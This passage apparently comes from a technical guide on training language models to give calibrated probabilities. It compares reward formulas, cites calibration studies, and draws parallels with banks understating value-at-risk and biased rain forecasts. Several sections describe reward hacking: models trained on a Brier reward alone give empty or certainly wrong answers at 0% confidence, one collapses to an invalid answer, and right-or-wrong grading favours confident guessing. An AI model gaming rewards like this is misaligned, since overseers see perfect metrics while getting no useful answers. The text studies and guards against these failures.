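Long training doesn't always have this effect. In the gene experiment, models went through the data 16 times, and those trained without division remained well calibrated on genes they had not seen. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide to training a forecaster, uses two passes through 1,024 questions but reports that most of the improvement comes in the first. Stopping after one pass therefore loses little of the improvement and prevents the model from being rewarded for memorising outcomes.

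A complete collapse is hard to reverse. If every rollout reports zero, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero even when the borrower defaults. The model learns nothing from the default unless at least one rollout reports a different value.

### Checks for each distortion

A developer can quickly detect several of these problems by using questions with known probabilities, such as the chance of rolling a six or drawing a red ball from a described mixture. The developer can write many such questions, draw outcomes at random, and compare the trained model's reports with the true probabilities.

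| Possible distortion | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the spread | Train copies with and without it on questions with known probabilities | Reports move away from the true figures toward 0% or 100%, while the hit rate stays the same |
| Noisy outcomes | Repeat the training with newly drawn outcomes for the same questions | The copies give very different reports |
| Corrupted reasoning | Remove the final number and ask another model what probability the reasoning supports | The two numbers agree less as training continues |
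| Clipping | Compute the expected reward for true risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% | Zero earns as much as the honest report, or more |
| Drift penalty | Train copies with several penalty strengths, including zero | A stronger penalty moves the average report toward the untrained model's |
| Drift to extremes | Test saved versions of the model on new questions throughout training | The share of reports below 1% or above 99% grows faster than outcomes justify |

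The clipping check requires no training, only the reward formula. For the last check, Thinking Machines tests its model every 16 updates, with eight forecasts per question. Testing this often is enough to catch a decline and return to an earlier version.

A model can pass the dice tests and still misjudge borrowers, because it may recognise a dice question and calculate the answer. The developer therefore also needs to test it on past loans that it did not see in training, with enough defaults to distinguish a reported risk of 1% from one of zero.

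## Experiments: rewarding an answer together with its stated confidence

Sometimes a bank wants an answer as well as a probability. For example, it might ask a model which company guaranteed a loan when the paperwork is incomplete and the evidence gives three candidates chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. The model names one company and states how likely that answer is to be right. Because the model chooses the answer, it also chooses the event its probability is about, which gives it a new way to earn reward without being useful.

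### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

The usual reward for question answering is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Naming the most likely guarantor earns 0.6 on average, naming the least likely earns 0.1, and "I don't know" earns 0, so even a model with almost no information does best to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

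The same incentive affects which models developers choose to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still answered slightly more questions correctly.

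They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and gave no final answer if the two disagreed. All four made fewer errors but gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who ranks models by hit rate would reject the safeguard.

A penalty for errors can make "I don't know" a better response than a guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, an error loses 3 points, and naming the 60% guarantor earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and say "I don't know" when it is large.

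Their evidence comes from proofs and from prompting models that were already trained. It shows that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of a model's overconfidence comes from training on a reward that favours guessing.

### Confidence after correctness training

A right-or-wrong reward ignores the stated confidence, so in principle it doesn't push that number up or down. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in practice in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then asked the model for its confidence in each answer.

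On HotpotQA, training raised the hit rate from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced the calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, the hit rate hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its hit rate. The untrained model's average confidence was therefore about 93% on both kinds of question, and training raised it to about 100%. Calibration error still fell on HotpotQA because the hit rate rose by more than the confidence did.

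### Confidence after preference training

Training on human preferences can reward confidence directly. Developers usually train the language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer and attached a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. A language model can therefore earn higher scores by stating high confidence every time.

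Language models seem to become more confident after such training. Leng and colleagues tested two models on common-sense questions. The models gave a wide range of confidence figures before the training and mostly high ones after it.

The effect on calibration error depends on whether the training prompts ask for a confidence figure. The researchers made twelve comparisons by testing Llama3-8B on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. Standard preference training, in which no prompt asked for confidence, lowered the calibration error in nine of them, partly because the hit rate often rose. In another run, a quarter of the single-question prompts asked for a confidence figure, so the reward model's bias could affect that figure. After this run, the calibration error was higher than before training in nine of the twelve comparisons. The second run supports the researchers' explanation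 better than the first, although the change in prompts may have had other effects.

One of their remedies rewards higher stated confidence when an answer scores above the recent average and penalizes it when the answer scores below. On the common-sense questions, this reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error to 0.046, compared with 0.173 under standard preference training. However, the adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best report is always 0% or 100%, as with absolute error. The method may have worked because training stopped well before the model reached those extremes. It also relies on the reward model to judge whether an answer is good.

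### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that uses the correct answer to score both the model's answer and its confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (p − y)².

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence earns −0.81.

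Let s be the chance that the chosen answer is right. By the Brier proof, the average squared gap is s(1 − s) + (p − s)². Subtracting this from the average correctness, s, gives an expected reward of

s² − (p − s)².

The model therefore does best to state a confidence of s, and an honest answer earns s² on average. Since s² rises with s, the model also does best to choose the most likely answer. In the guarantor example, honest answers naming the three companies earn averages of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01.

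The RLCR reward is closely related to the error penalties above. Suppose a test picks a threshold t at random between 0% and 100%, and the model answers only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and declining scores t. This scoring gives the same incentive as the error penalty. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is half the RLCR reward plus half a point. The RLCR reward is also twice the profit from buying shares in a recommended project, in the earlier example of a forecaster with a stake in the result.

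The RLCR formula weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected right-or-wrong reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 80% to 85% adds 0.0825 to the expected RLCR reward. A developer could offset this by giving two points for a correct answer. The expected reward for stating confidence honestly would then be s + s², where s is the chance of being right, and the best confidence to state would stay the same.

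### Wrong answers on purpose

If the reward left out the correctness term and scored only the accuracy of the stated confidence, the model could earn a perfect score by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table gives the expected reward for this strategy and for honest answers with different chances of being right.

| Answer | Correctness only | Brier reward only | Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness plus log score |
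|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% chance of being right | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% chance | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% chance | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% chance | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the Brier reward alone, the certainly wrong answer scores higher than every honest answer unless the model is sure of being right. Adding a point for correctness solves this problem for the Brier reward but not for the log score. With the log score and the added point, the certainly wrong answer still scores higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

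The difference depends on how quickly the penalty for honest uncertainty can grow. Under the Brier reward, an answer with chance s of being correct has a penalty of s(1 − s), which grows at a rate of 1 − 2s as s increases. That rate is never above 1, so one point for correctness always offsets the growth in the penalty. Half a point would not be enough, because an answer certain to be wrong would then score higher than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

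Under the log score, the penalty rises at a rate of ln((1 − s)/s). This rate is 2.2 when s is 10% and 4.6 when s is 1%, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero, so no fixed number of points for correctness can offset it on every question. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule works if the gap between its penalties for a right and a wrong answer is bounded and the correctness term is at least as large as that bound. A developer who prefers the log score could limit reports to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as in the comparison of five rewards. The bound would then be about 6.9, so 7 points for a correct answer would be enough.

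Both failures can occur in real training. Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model with the Brier reward alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its hit rate fell to zero. Its Brier score and calibration error were also zero, the best possible values, so a developer who watched only those two measures would have thought the training had succeeded.

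The researchers tested the log score on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The instructions also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with 0% confidence. The model trained on correctness plus the log score gave this answer almost every time and never guessed correctly. The model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. But training with correctness plus the log score didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA. There the model was right 59.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than under RLCR. The researchers think that collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The game's instructions may also have made collapse more likely by mentioning the invalid answer.

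Another way to prevent this gaming is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answer. When the researchers applied the Brier updates only to the model's stated confidence and its analysis of its own uncertainty, the hit rate stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

### Results of RLCR

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table compares RLCR with correctness training and with a separate classifier, a second model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers are right. AUC measures how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

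| Method | Hit rate, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUC | Hit rate, six other datasets | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness training, while RLCR's hit rate was less than one percentage point lower. On mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness training, and the hit rates were 72.7% and 72.9%, respectively.

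A model that stated 62% every time could achieve a low calibration error on HotpotQA, but it would have a Brier score of about 0.235 and an AUC of 0.5. The RLCR model had a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.69, so it had learned to tell some of its correct answers from its wrong ones, but far from perfectly.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. The gain depends on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

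Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar questions, with an error of 0.21. When the researchers sampled several mutually exclusive answers to the same question, the stated confidences often added up to more than 100%. Averages over datasets can also mislead. On one set of common-sense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because it was nearly always certain.

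### Separate classifiers and a 2026 replication

A separate classifier judges answers that another model has already written, so it cannot improve its score by changing them. A developer can train it with any proper scoring rule, including the log score, without encouraging wrong answers. The drawback is that the developer must train and run a second large model.

Classifiers also did well on familiar questions. In the mathematics experiment, the classifier matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and had a higher AUC, 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar questions after mathematics training, calibration error was 0.25 for RLCR and 0.33 for the classifier, although a classifier trained on the Brier score reached 0.27. A bank whose questions resemble its training data may lose little by using a classifier.

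The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR causes no loss in accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison, training on the same mathematics problems, and found a result less favourable to RLCR. They also tested their own variant, RL-ARC. The table shows two of their three models.

| Model and method | Hit rate, mathematics | Calibration error | Hit rate, other tasks | Calibration error |
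|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, correctness | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR again improved calibration in every comparison, but it lowered the hit rate on mathematics by 2 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 with Llama-8B. Part of the reason may be RLCR's weaker incentive to improve on hard questions, since the mathematics tests included competition problems, where the model's chance of success is often low. Lee and Lee also had more reason to tune their own method than RLCR.

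RL-ARC asks the model for a second figure, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the squared gap between the two confidence figures grows. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the square of the confidence in the reasoning grows.

With these penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If each penalty had a strength of 0.5, a model would earn the highest expected reward by stating about 54% confidence in an answer that had a 60% chance of being right. The model gains by reporting low confidence in its reasoning, in case the answer is wrong, and the penalty on the gap between the two confidences then lowers its stated confidence in the answer. This bias may help explain RL-ARC's lower calibration error, because models trained with RLCR were still overconfident on many questions. The same bias would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

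### From answers to events

These experiments show that a proper score can train a model to state honest probabilities, though none of them tested the trained models on future events. The experiments on news events support the same conclusion more directly. A model trained on factual questions may still not estimate default risks well, and the weaker results on unfamiliar questions give some reason to doubt that it would.

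Learning calibration is also easier with factual questions. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, and the answers could differ. If 20 of the 32 are right, that one question gives a fairly good estimate of the model's chance of success. With a loan, all 32 responses would share a single outcome.

The uncertainty is different too. The guarantor's name is fixed, and a model with better documents could become almost certain of it, but a loan may still have a 20% risk of default after the model has read everything available. A model trained on factual questions learns how often its own answers are right, which is a different skill from judging how often similar borrowers default. Because it names the answer it thinks most likely, it also seldom has to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

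Yes-or-no forecasts leave a model less room to game the reward. "Yes, with 20% confidence" and "no, with 80% confidence" express the same forecast, and both have an expected Brier reward of −0.16 when the true risk is 20%. Unless the outcome is certain, the model cannot choose an answer that is sure to be wrong, so the Brier reward needs no extra term for correctness.

The problem returns if the model can choose which events to forecast. Suppose a bank asks for the five main risks to a borrower, with a probability for each. Under the Brier reward alone, the model would score highest by listing five impossible events at 0%. If it also earned a point for every listed event that happens, it would score highest by listing near-certain events, such as the borrower publishing its annual accounts. The bank can prevent both by writing the list of events itself and scoring the model on all of them.

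## Observation: banks that gain from reporting low risk

Large banks have worked for decades under a rule that rewards low risk estimates. Supervisors make them hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. In 1996 the Basel Committee began to let banks calculate this requirement from their own estimates of value-at-risk (VaR), here the loss a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A low estimate frees capital for other uses. But banks also record their daily losses, so supervisors and researchers can check the estimates.

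### How the rule set capital

The core of the rule was a simple product:

capital = k × reported VaR,

where the VaR is for a ten-day period, averaged over the previous 60 trading days, and k is a multiplier between 3 and 4. The multiplier depended on the number of exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than its one-day VaR. Under the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, in a version that took effect in December 2019, supervisors count exceptions every quarter over the latest 250 trading days. An honest VaR produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

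The table shows the Committee's three zones and the chance of landing in each. The chances are calculated assuming that exceptions are independent and, in the two understated cases, that losses follow a normal distribution.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier k | Honest VaR | VaR 12% too low | VaR 19% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
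| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject one honest bank in nine and still accept 44% of banks whose VaR was 12% too low. In the yellow zone, supervisors normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, they raise it to 4 almost automatically, and they can forbid a seriously flawed model.

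### What a false report saves

Suppose a bank's true VaR is 100 and its losses are normally distributed. With a multiplier of 3, an honest report requires capital of 300. If the bank reports 70, its losses will exceed the reported VaR on 5.2% of days, or about 13 days in 250. This puts the bank in the red zone and raises its multiplier to 4, but its required capital is still only 280. Because the multiplier stops at 4, any report below 75 requires less capital than an honest one. The bank's main reason not to underreport is that the supervisor might withdraw its model and impose a standard formula, which could require much more capital.

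Luck also affects the multiplier. The next table averages over every possible number of exceptions, assuming that supervisors always apply the increases and never withdraw the model.

| Reported VaR | Average exceptions | Average multiplier | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.05 | 305 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 3.26 | 294 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 3.95 | 277 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 4.00 | 200 |

A bank that reports 90 saves only a little, because the multiplier rises almost as fast as the report falls. The Committee designed the yellow zone to work this way. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. Under a normal distribution, the correct VaR would be about 1.14 times as large, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4, the multiplier for five exceptions. The increase therefore roughly restores the missing capital but adds no penalty.

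The penalty also comes late. Suppose the bank had no exceptions in the previous year and starts to report 70. It will have about 3 exceptions after one quarter, 6 or 7 after two, and nearly 10 after three. It needs capital of only 210 for the first two quarters, about 250 for the third, and 270 to 280 from then on. A bank that is short of capital today may value the delay more than the saving.

### Exceptions after a fall in equity

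Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested whether banks understate VaR when capital is scarce. They hand-collected VaR figures and exception counts from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, which gave them 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. They measured each bank's equity as a share of its total assets at the start of a quarter, then counted exceptions during that quarter. They avoided official capital ratios for the main test because a lower VaR raises those ratios automatically.

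Exceptions distinguish misreporting from risk-taking. If a bank doubles all its trading positions, its losses double, but so does its true VaR, so an honest bank will still have an exception on one day in 100. A bank short of capital might take more risk or less, but neither choice should change how often it has exceptions as long as its reported VaR changes with the risk. The level of VaR alone could not reveal misreporting, since a bank with a low VaR may simply be cautious.

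A bank that reports its VaR honestly should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. Banks averaged close to that over the whole period, at 0.54, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They therefore seem to have overstated their risk in calm years. One reason may be that banks often count fees as trading income, which the Basel Committee warns can mask problems with a model.

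When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, a large drop from roughly 5.6% of assets to 3.4%, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. For an average bank in the sample, 20% of the 2008 capital charge for trading would have been about 330 million dollars.

The result comes from a regression that compares each bank with its own average, to remove lasting differences in modelling skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, to remove market shocks that hit all of them equally. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising new capital is harder. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with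 4.35 more exceptions.

### Could the models simply have failed?

A bank unprepared for the 2007 crisis could have lost equity and had an outdated model at the same time. It would then have had more exceptions without intending to understate risk, and neither comparison in the regression would remove this effect.

Begley and colleagues found that the result held when they left out 2007, to allow banks time to update their models, and when they accounted for each bank's earlier exceptions. They also found fairly weak evidence that banks with less equity raised their VaR less after periods of market volatility, as one would expect if those banks were choosing convenient assumptions.

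Their most direct check uses the jump in the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 at the fifth exception. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with four, so it has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. A bank with four can expect to reach five even if it reports honestly, so it has less to lose from reporting low risk. Its model is probably not much worse than the first bank's, because a difference of one exception is often luck.

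Banks that had four to seven exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for banks that had two or three. The link between low equity and later exceptions was also stronger above the threshold, and Begley and colleagues found no similar pattern when they tried other thresholds.

This test provides limited evidence because only 24 of the 445 observations in the full comparison were in the yellow group. A bank with seven exceptions in three quarters, when an honestly reported VaR should produce about two, is also likely to have a bad model, so comparing it with a bank that had two doesn't isolate the effect of the jump in the penalty.

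The evidence also depends on data from the financial crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect of equity from zero in the full regression. That is consistent with strategic reporting, since capital is most valuable in a crisis, but also with failing models. The study makes deliberate understatement of risk during the crisis plausible but provides little evidence about ordinary years.

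### Different estimates for the same loan

Banks also estimate the probability that borrowers will default, and many use these estimates to set the capital they hold against loans. There is no count of exceptions for these estimates, and Plosser and Santos (2014) point out in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that there is no specified penalty for a poor model. Defaults are also too rare to show quickly that an estimate is too low.

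Plosser and Santos avoided this problem by comparing banks with one another. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower on one contract, so their estimates of its default risk should agree. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter, using confidential US supervisory data for 2010 to 2013 that covered 15 banks and about 15,000 loans. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

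Banks with less capital reported lower risks. On average, a bank's risk estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point its main capital ratio was lower. When loans were weighted by size, the gap between the estimates of banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. Lowering a default risk estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% would cut the capital required for a typical loan by about a sixth.

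These differences have several possible innocent explanations, and the loan data deal with some better than others:

- A changing economy cannot explain them, because the banks assessed the same borrower at the same time.
- Poor skill should make estimates erratic, but it gives no obvious reason for them to be low at banks short of capital.
- A bank might be optimistic by temperament and hold little capital for the same reason. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting attitude to risk.
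- A bank might join only the loans it considers unusually safe. Banks that arrange a loan have less freedom to choose this way, and the pattern was at least as strong among them.

The understatement was also greater for large loans, where it would save more capital, and for loans to private companies, where it would be harder to detect. The default estimates of banks with less capital explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their reports. Plosser and Santos reached the same conclusions in the published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

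However, comparing banks with the median would miss the problem if every bank in a syndicate understated the risk, and a bank below the median might sometimes be the most accurate. Plosser and Santos describe a German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig that looked at defaults. Banks gave lower default estimates to loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates than to loans under a standard formula, yet the first group defaulted more often.

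Not all disagreement between banks is strategic. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *ARE BANKS' INTERNAL RISK PARAMETERS CONSISTENT?*, compared nine large US banks' estimates for shared loans and also found wide differences, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. When the Basel Committee asked banks to assess one hypothetical portfolio, their capital requirements averaged around 10% but differed by up to four percentage points, according to Money and Banking's *Bank capital requirements*. The exercise could not show why the banks disagreed.

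### Choosing a convenient model

A bank can lower its VaR without falsifying any numbers because it has some freedom to choose its model. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied three of these modelling choices at 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019.

The first choice is how to generate possible losses. Historical simulation replays past market movements, while Monte Carlo simulation draws many random movements from a statistical model, which covers a wider range of scenarios. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported a VaR about 10% higher in the most cautious comparison, and had 57% fewer exceptions. The second choice is whether to model ten-day losses directly or to scale up a one-day VaR. Banks that scaled up reported a VaR about 13% higher and had 70% fewer exceptions.

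The third choice is how much past data to use. Banks that used more than the required one year of data reported a VaR about 50% higher, but they also had 38% more exceptions. If the extra data had simply made the estimates more cautious, these banks should have had fewer exceptions. Almost no bank changed how much data it used during the study, so the 50% may partly reflect other differences between banks, such as the size of their trading positions.

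Banks with little equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the cautious choice. Using a looser model did not noticeably raise the chance of a penalty, since the average bank had only 0.35 exceptions a quarter and the multiplier rises only when a bank has five in a year. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the published version, reports in its abstract that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk.

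A bank can understate its risk simply by choosing among unbiased models. Suppose it builds ten models whose VaR estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10%. If it adopts the model with the lowest VaR, it will understate its risk by about 15% on average. Every modeller may have worked in good faith, and the bank can defend each assumption in the model it chose.

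Supervisors seem to make some difference. Mariathasan and colleagues found that when model changes needed official approval, banks with little equity were no more likely than others to get a looser model approved. In countries with more supervisors per bank, banks with high and low equity chose more similar models. But these are comparisons between countries and banks, and countries with more supervisors may differ in other ways.

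### Penalties that would make honesty pay

The simplest fix is to remove the cap on the multiplier. The multiplier would have to be about 4.3 for a report of 70 to require as much capital as an honest report of 100, and 6 for a report of 50. Those multipliers would only cancel the saving in capital, and the bank would still gain from the delay and from the chance of escaping notice, so the penalty has to exceed the saving.

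In a model by Cuoco and Liu, which Mariathasan and colleagues describe, the threat of higher capital requirements later can limit risk-taking and lead banks to report honestly if it is strong enough. *Market Risks, Internal Models, and Optimal Regulation* derives necessary conditions for honest reporting and applies them to the 1996 rules. A penalty works less well on a bank close to failure, because the bank may expect to be bankrupt before the penalty is due.

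Begley and colleagues argue that the size of the penalty should depend on how scarce capital was when the bank made its report. Suppose a false report lets a bank hold 90 dollars less capital this year but requires it to hold 100 dollars more next year. If holding a dollar of capital costs the bank 20 cents this year and 5 cents next year, the false report saves it 18 dollars this year and costs it 5 dollars next year. A penalty that looks adequate in normal times can therefore fail to deter false reports in a crisis.

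They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, so that supervisors don't punish a bank for a shock that surprised everyone. But if most banks understate their risk in a crisis, this comparison will make their exceptions look normal. Plosser and Santos warn that comparisons may also lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report instead of what they believe.

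A supervisor could also fine banks every day under the proper scoring rule for VaR, with its penalties of 0.99 and 0.01 for each dollar of error. Banks would still have some incentive to report a low VaR, because it would reduce the capital they need. Suppose the multiplier stays at 3 and capital costs the bank 10% a year. Lowering the one-day VaR by a dollar then saves 3 × √10 × 0.10, or about 0.95 dollars a year, which is 0.0038 dollars per trading day. The bank does best by reporting a VaR with a 1.38% chance of an exception instead of 1%. With normal losses, that VaR would be about 5% too low. Doubling the fines would reduce the error to about 3%.

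### Limits on the models themselves

Supervisors can instead restrict what a bank may do with its model. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest requiring Monte Carlo simulation, or setting minimum capital levels for banks that use other methods. Stricter rules about methods would leave banks less room to pick one because it gives low risk estimates. They would also make banks' models more alike, so a risk that the approved method misses would go unnoticed at every bank that uses it.

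A floor limits the gain from a low figure without requiring anyone to prove that the figure is false. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms set a floor for risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors calculate a bank's required capital. A bank's own models can reduce this total to no less than 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the standard total is 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank has to use 72.5, and it gains nothing by lowering its own figure to 50. However, a bank whose true figure is 60 has to hold more capital than its risk justifies. The same reforms ended the use of banks' own models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or computer failures.

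The Committee has also replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for market-risk capital at banks that use their own models (Bank for International Settlements, *Internal models approach*, January 2023). Expected shortfall takes account of the size of losses beyond the VaR. But it depends more heavily on rare losses, so the choice of past data can affect it even more than it affects VaR.

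Supervisors still check models by counting VaR exceptions, partly because expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own. The Basel Committee still sorts bank-wide results into coloured zones, though the yellow zone is now amber. It has added tests for each trading desk, including one that compares the profits and losses a risk model implies with those the desk records. Testing by desk makes a poor model easier to detect when models elsewhere in the bank are sound.

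Basel standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them, so the rule a bank follows in 2026 depends on where it operates. *The tower of Basel III*, a comparison of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes implementation of the standards as fragmented. In 2023, the US Federal Reserve proposed that large banks stop using their own models for credit and operational risk but still be allowed to use them for market risk.

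### From banks to trained models

The arithmetic of the multiplier applies to trained models as well as banks. If a model gains more from understating a risk than the fixed penalty it receives when a check catches it, training will favour understatement. A check that penalises only large numbers of misses will also leave moderate understatement unpenalised, as the green zone does.

The example of the ten honest models applies even more directly to banks. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model ten times, with different data or random seeds. If it deploys the version that reports the lowest risk, its risk estimate will be too low, even if it trained every version with a proper scoring rule. The bank should choose a version by its score on past outcomes before anyone calculates how much capital each would save.

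The 20% estimate for banks that had lost equity in a crisis can't be used to predict how far a language model would shift toward low figures, because a model has no capital to save and responds to whatever reward its developer applies. Bank employees may also know the true figure and worry about being caught, whereas a model can learn to give low figures without any knowledge of the true one.

Developers can also reward a model only for accuracy, keeping the consequences of its forecasts out of the reward. Bank supervisors lack this option because they need capital requirements to rise with risk, which means a bank will always gain something by reporting low risk.

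Developers could test such a model by making the same comparison between default estimates and interest rates. They could ask it for a borrower's default risk in one session and a fair interest rate for that borrower in another. If it reports a risk of 1% but recommends a rate that would make sense only if the risk were 5%, they have reason to suspect the reported risk, even before any borrower has defaulted.

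## Observation: weather services, health-care scores and AI agents under test

Banks gain when they report low risk. A company that forecasts the weather may gain by overstating the chance of rain, because a viewer who carries an umbrella for nothing complains less than one who gets wet. Rain forecasts are also much easier to check than estimates of trading losses or defaults, because forecasters make one for every town every day and can see by evening whether it rained.

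### Rain forecasts that were too high

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations with hourly rain records from nearby weather stations. The forecasts were for the same day and up to nine days ahead. The Weather Channel, a large American television network and website, kept no archive, so Bickel and Kim recorded the forecasts from its website every day from November 2004 to January 2006.

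When the site's same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Across all same-day forecasts, the average chance given was 23.2% and it rained in 18.0% of cases, a bias of 5.2 percentage points. More than a quarter of the forecasts were 20%, and these accounted for about 4.1 of the 5.2 points.

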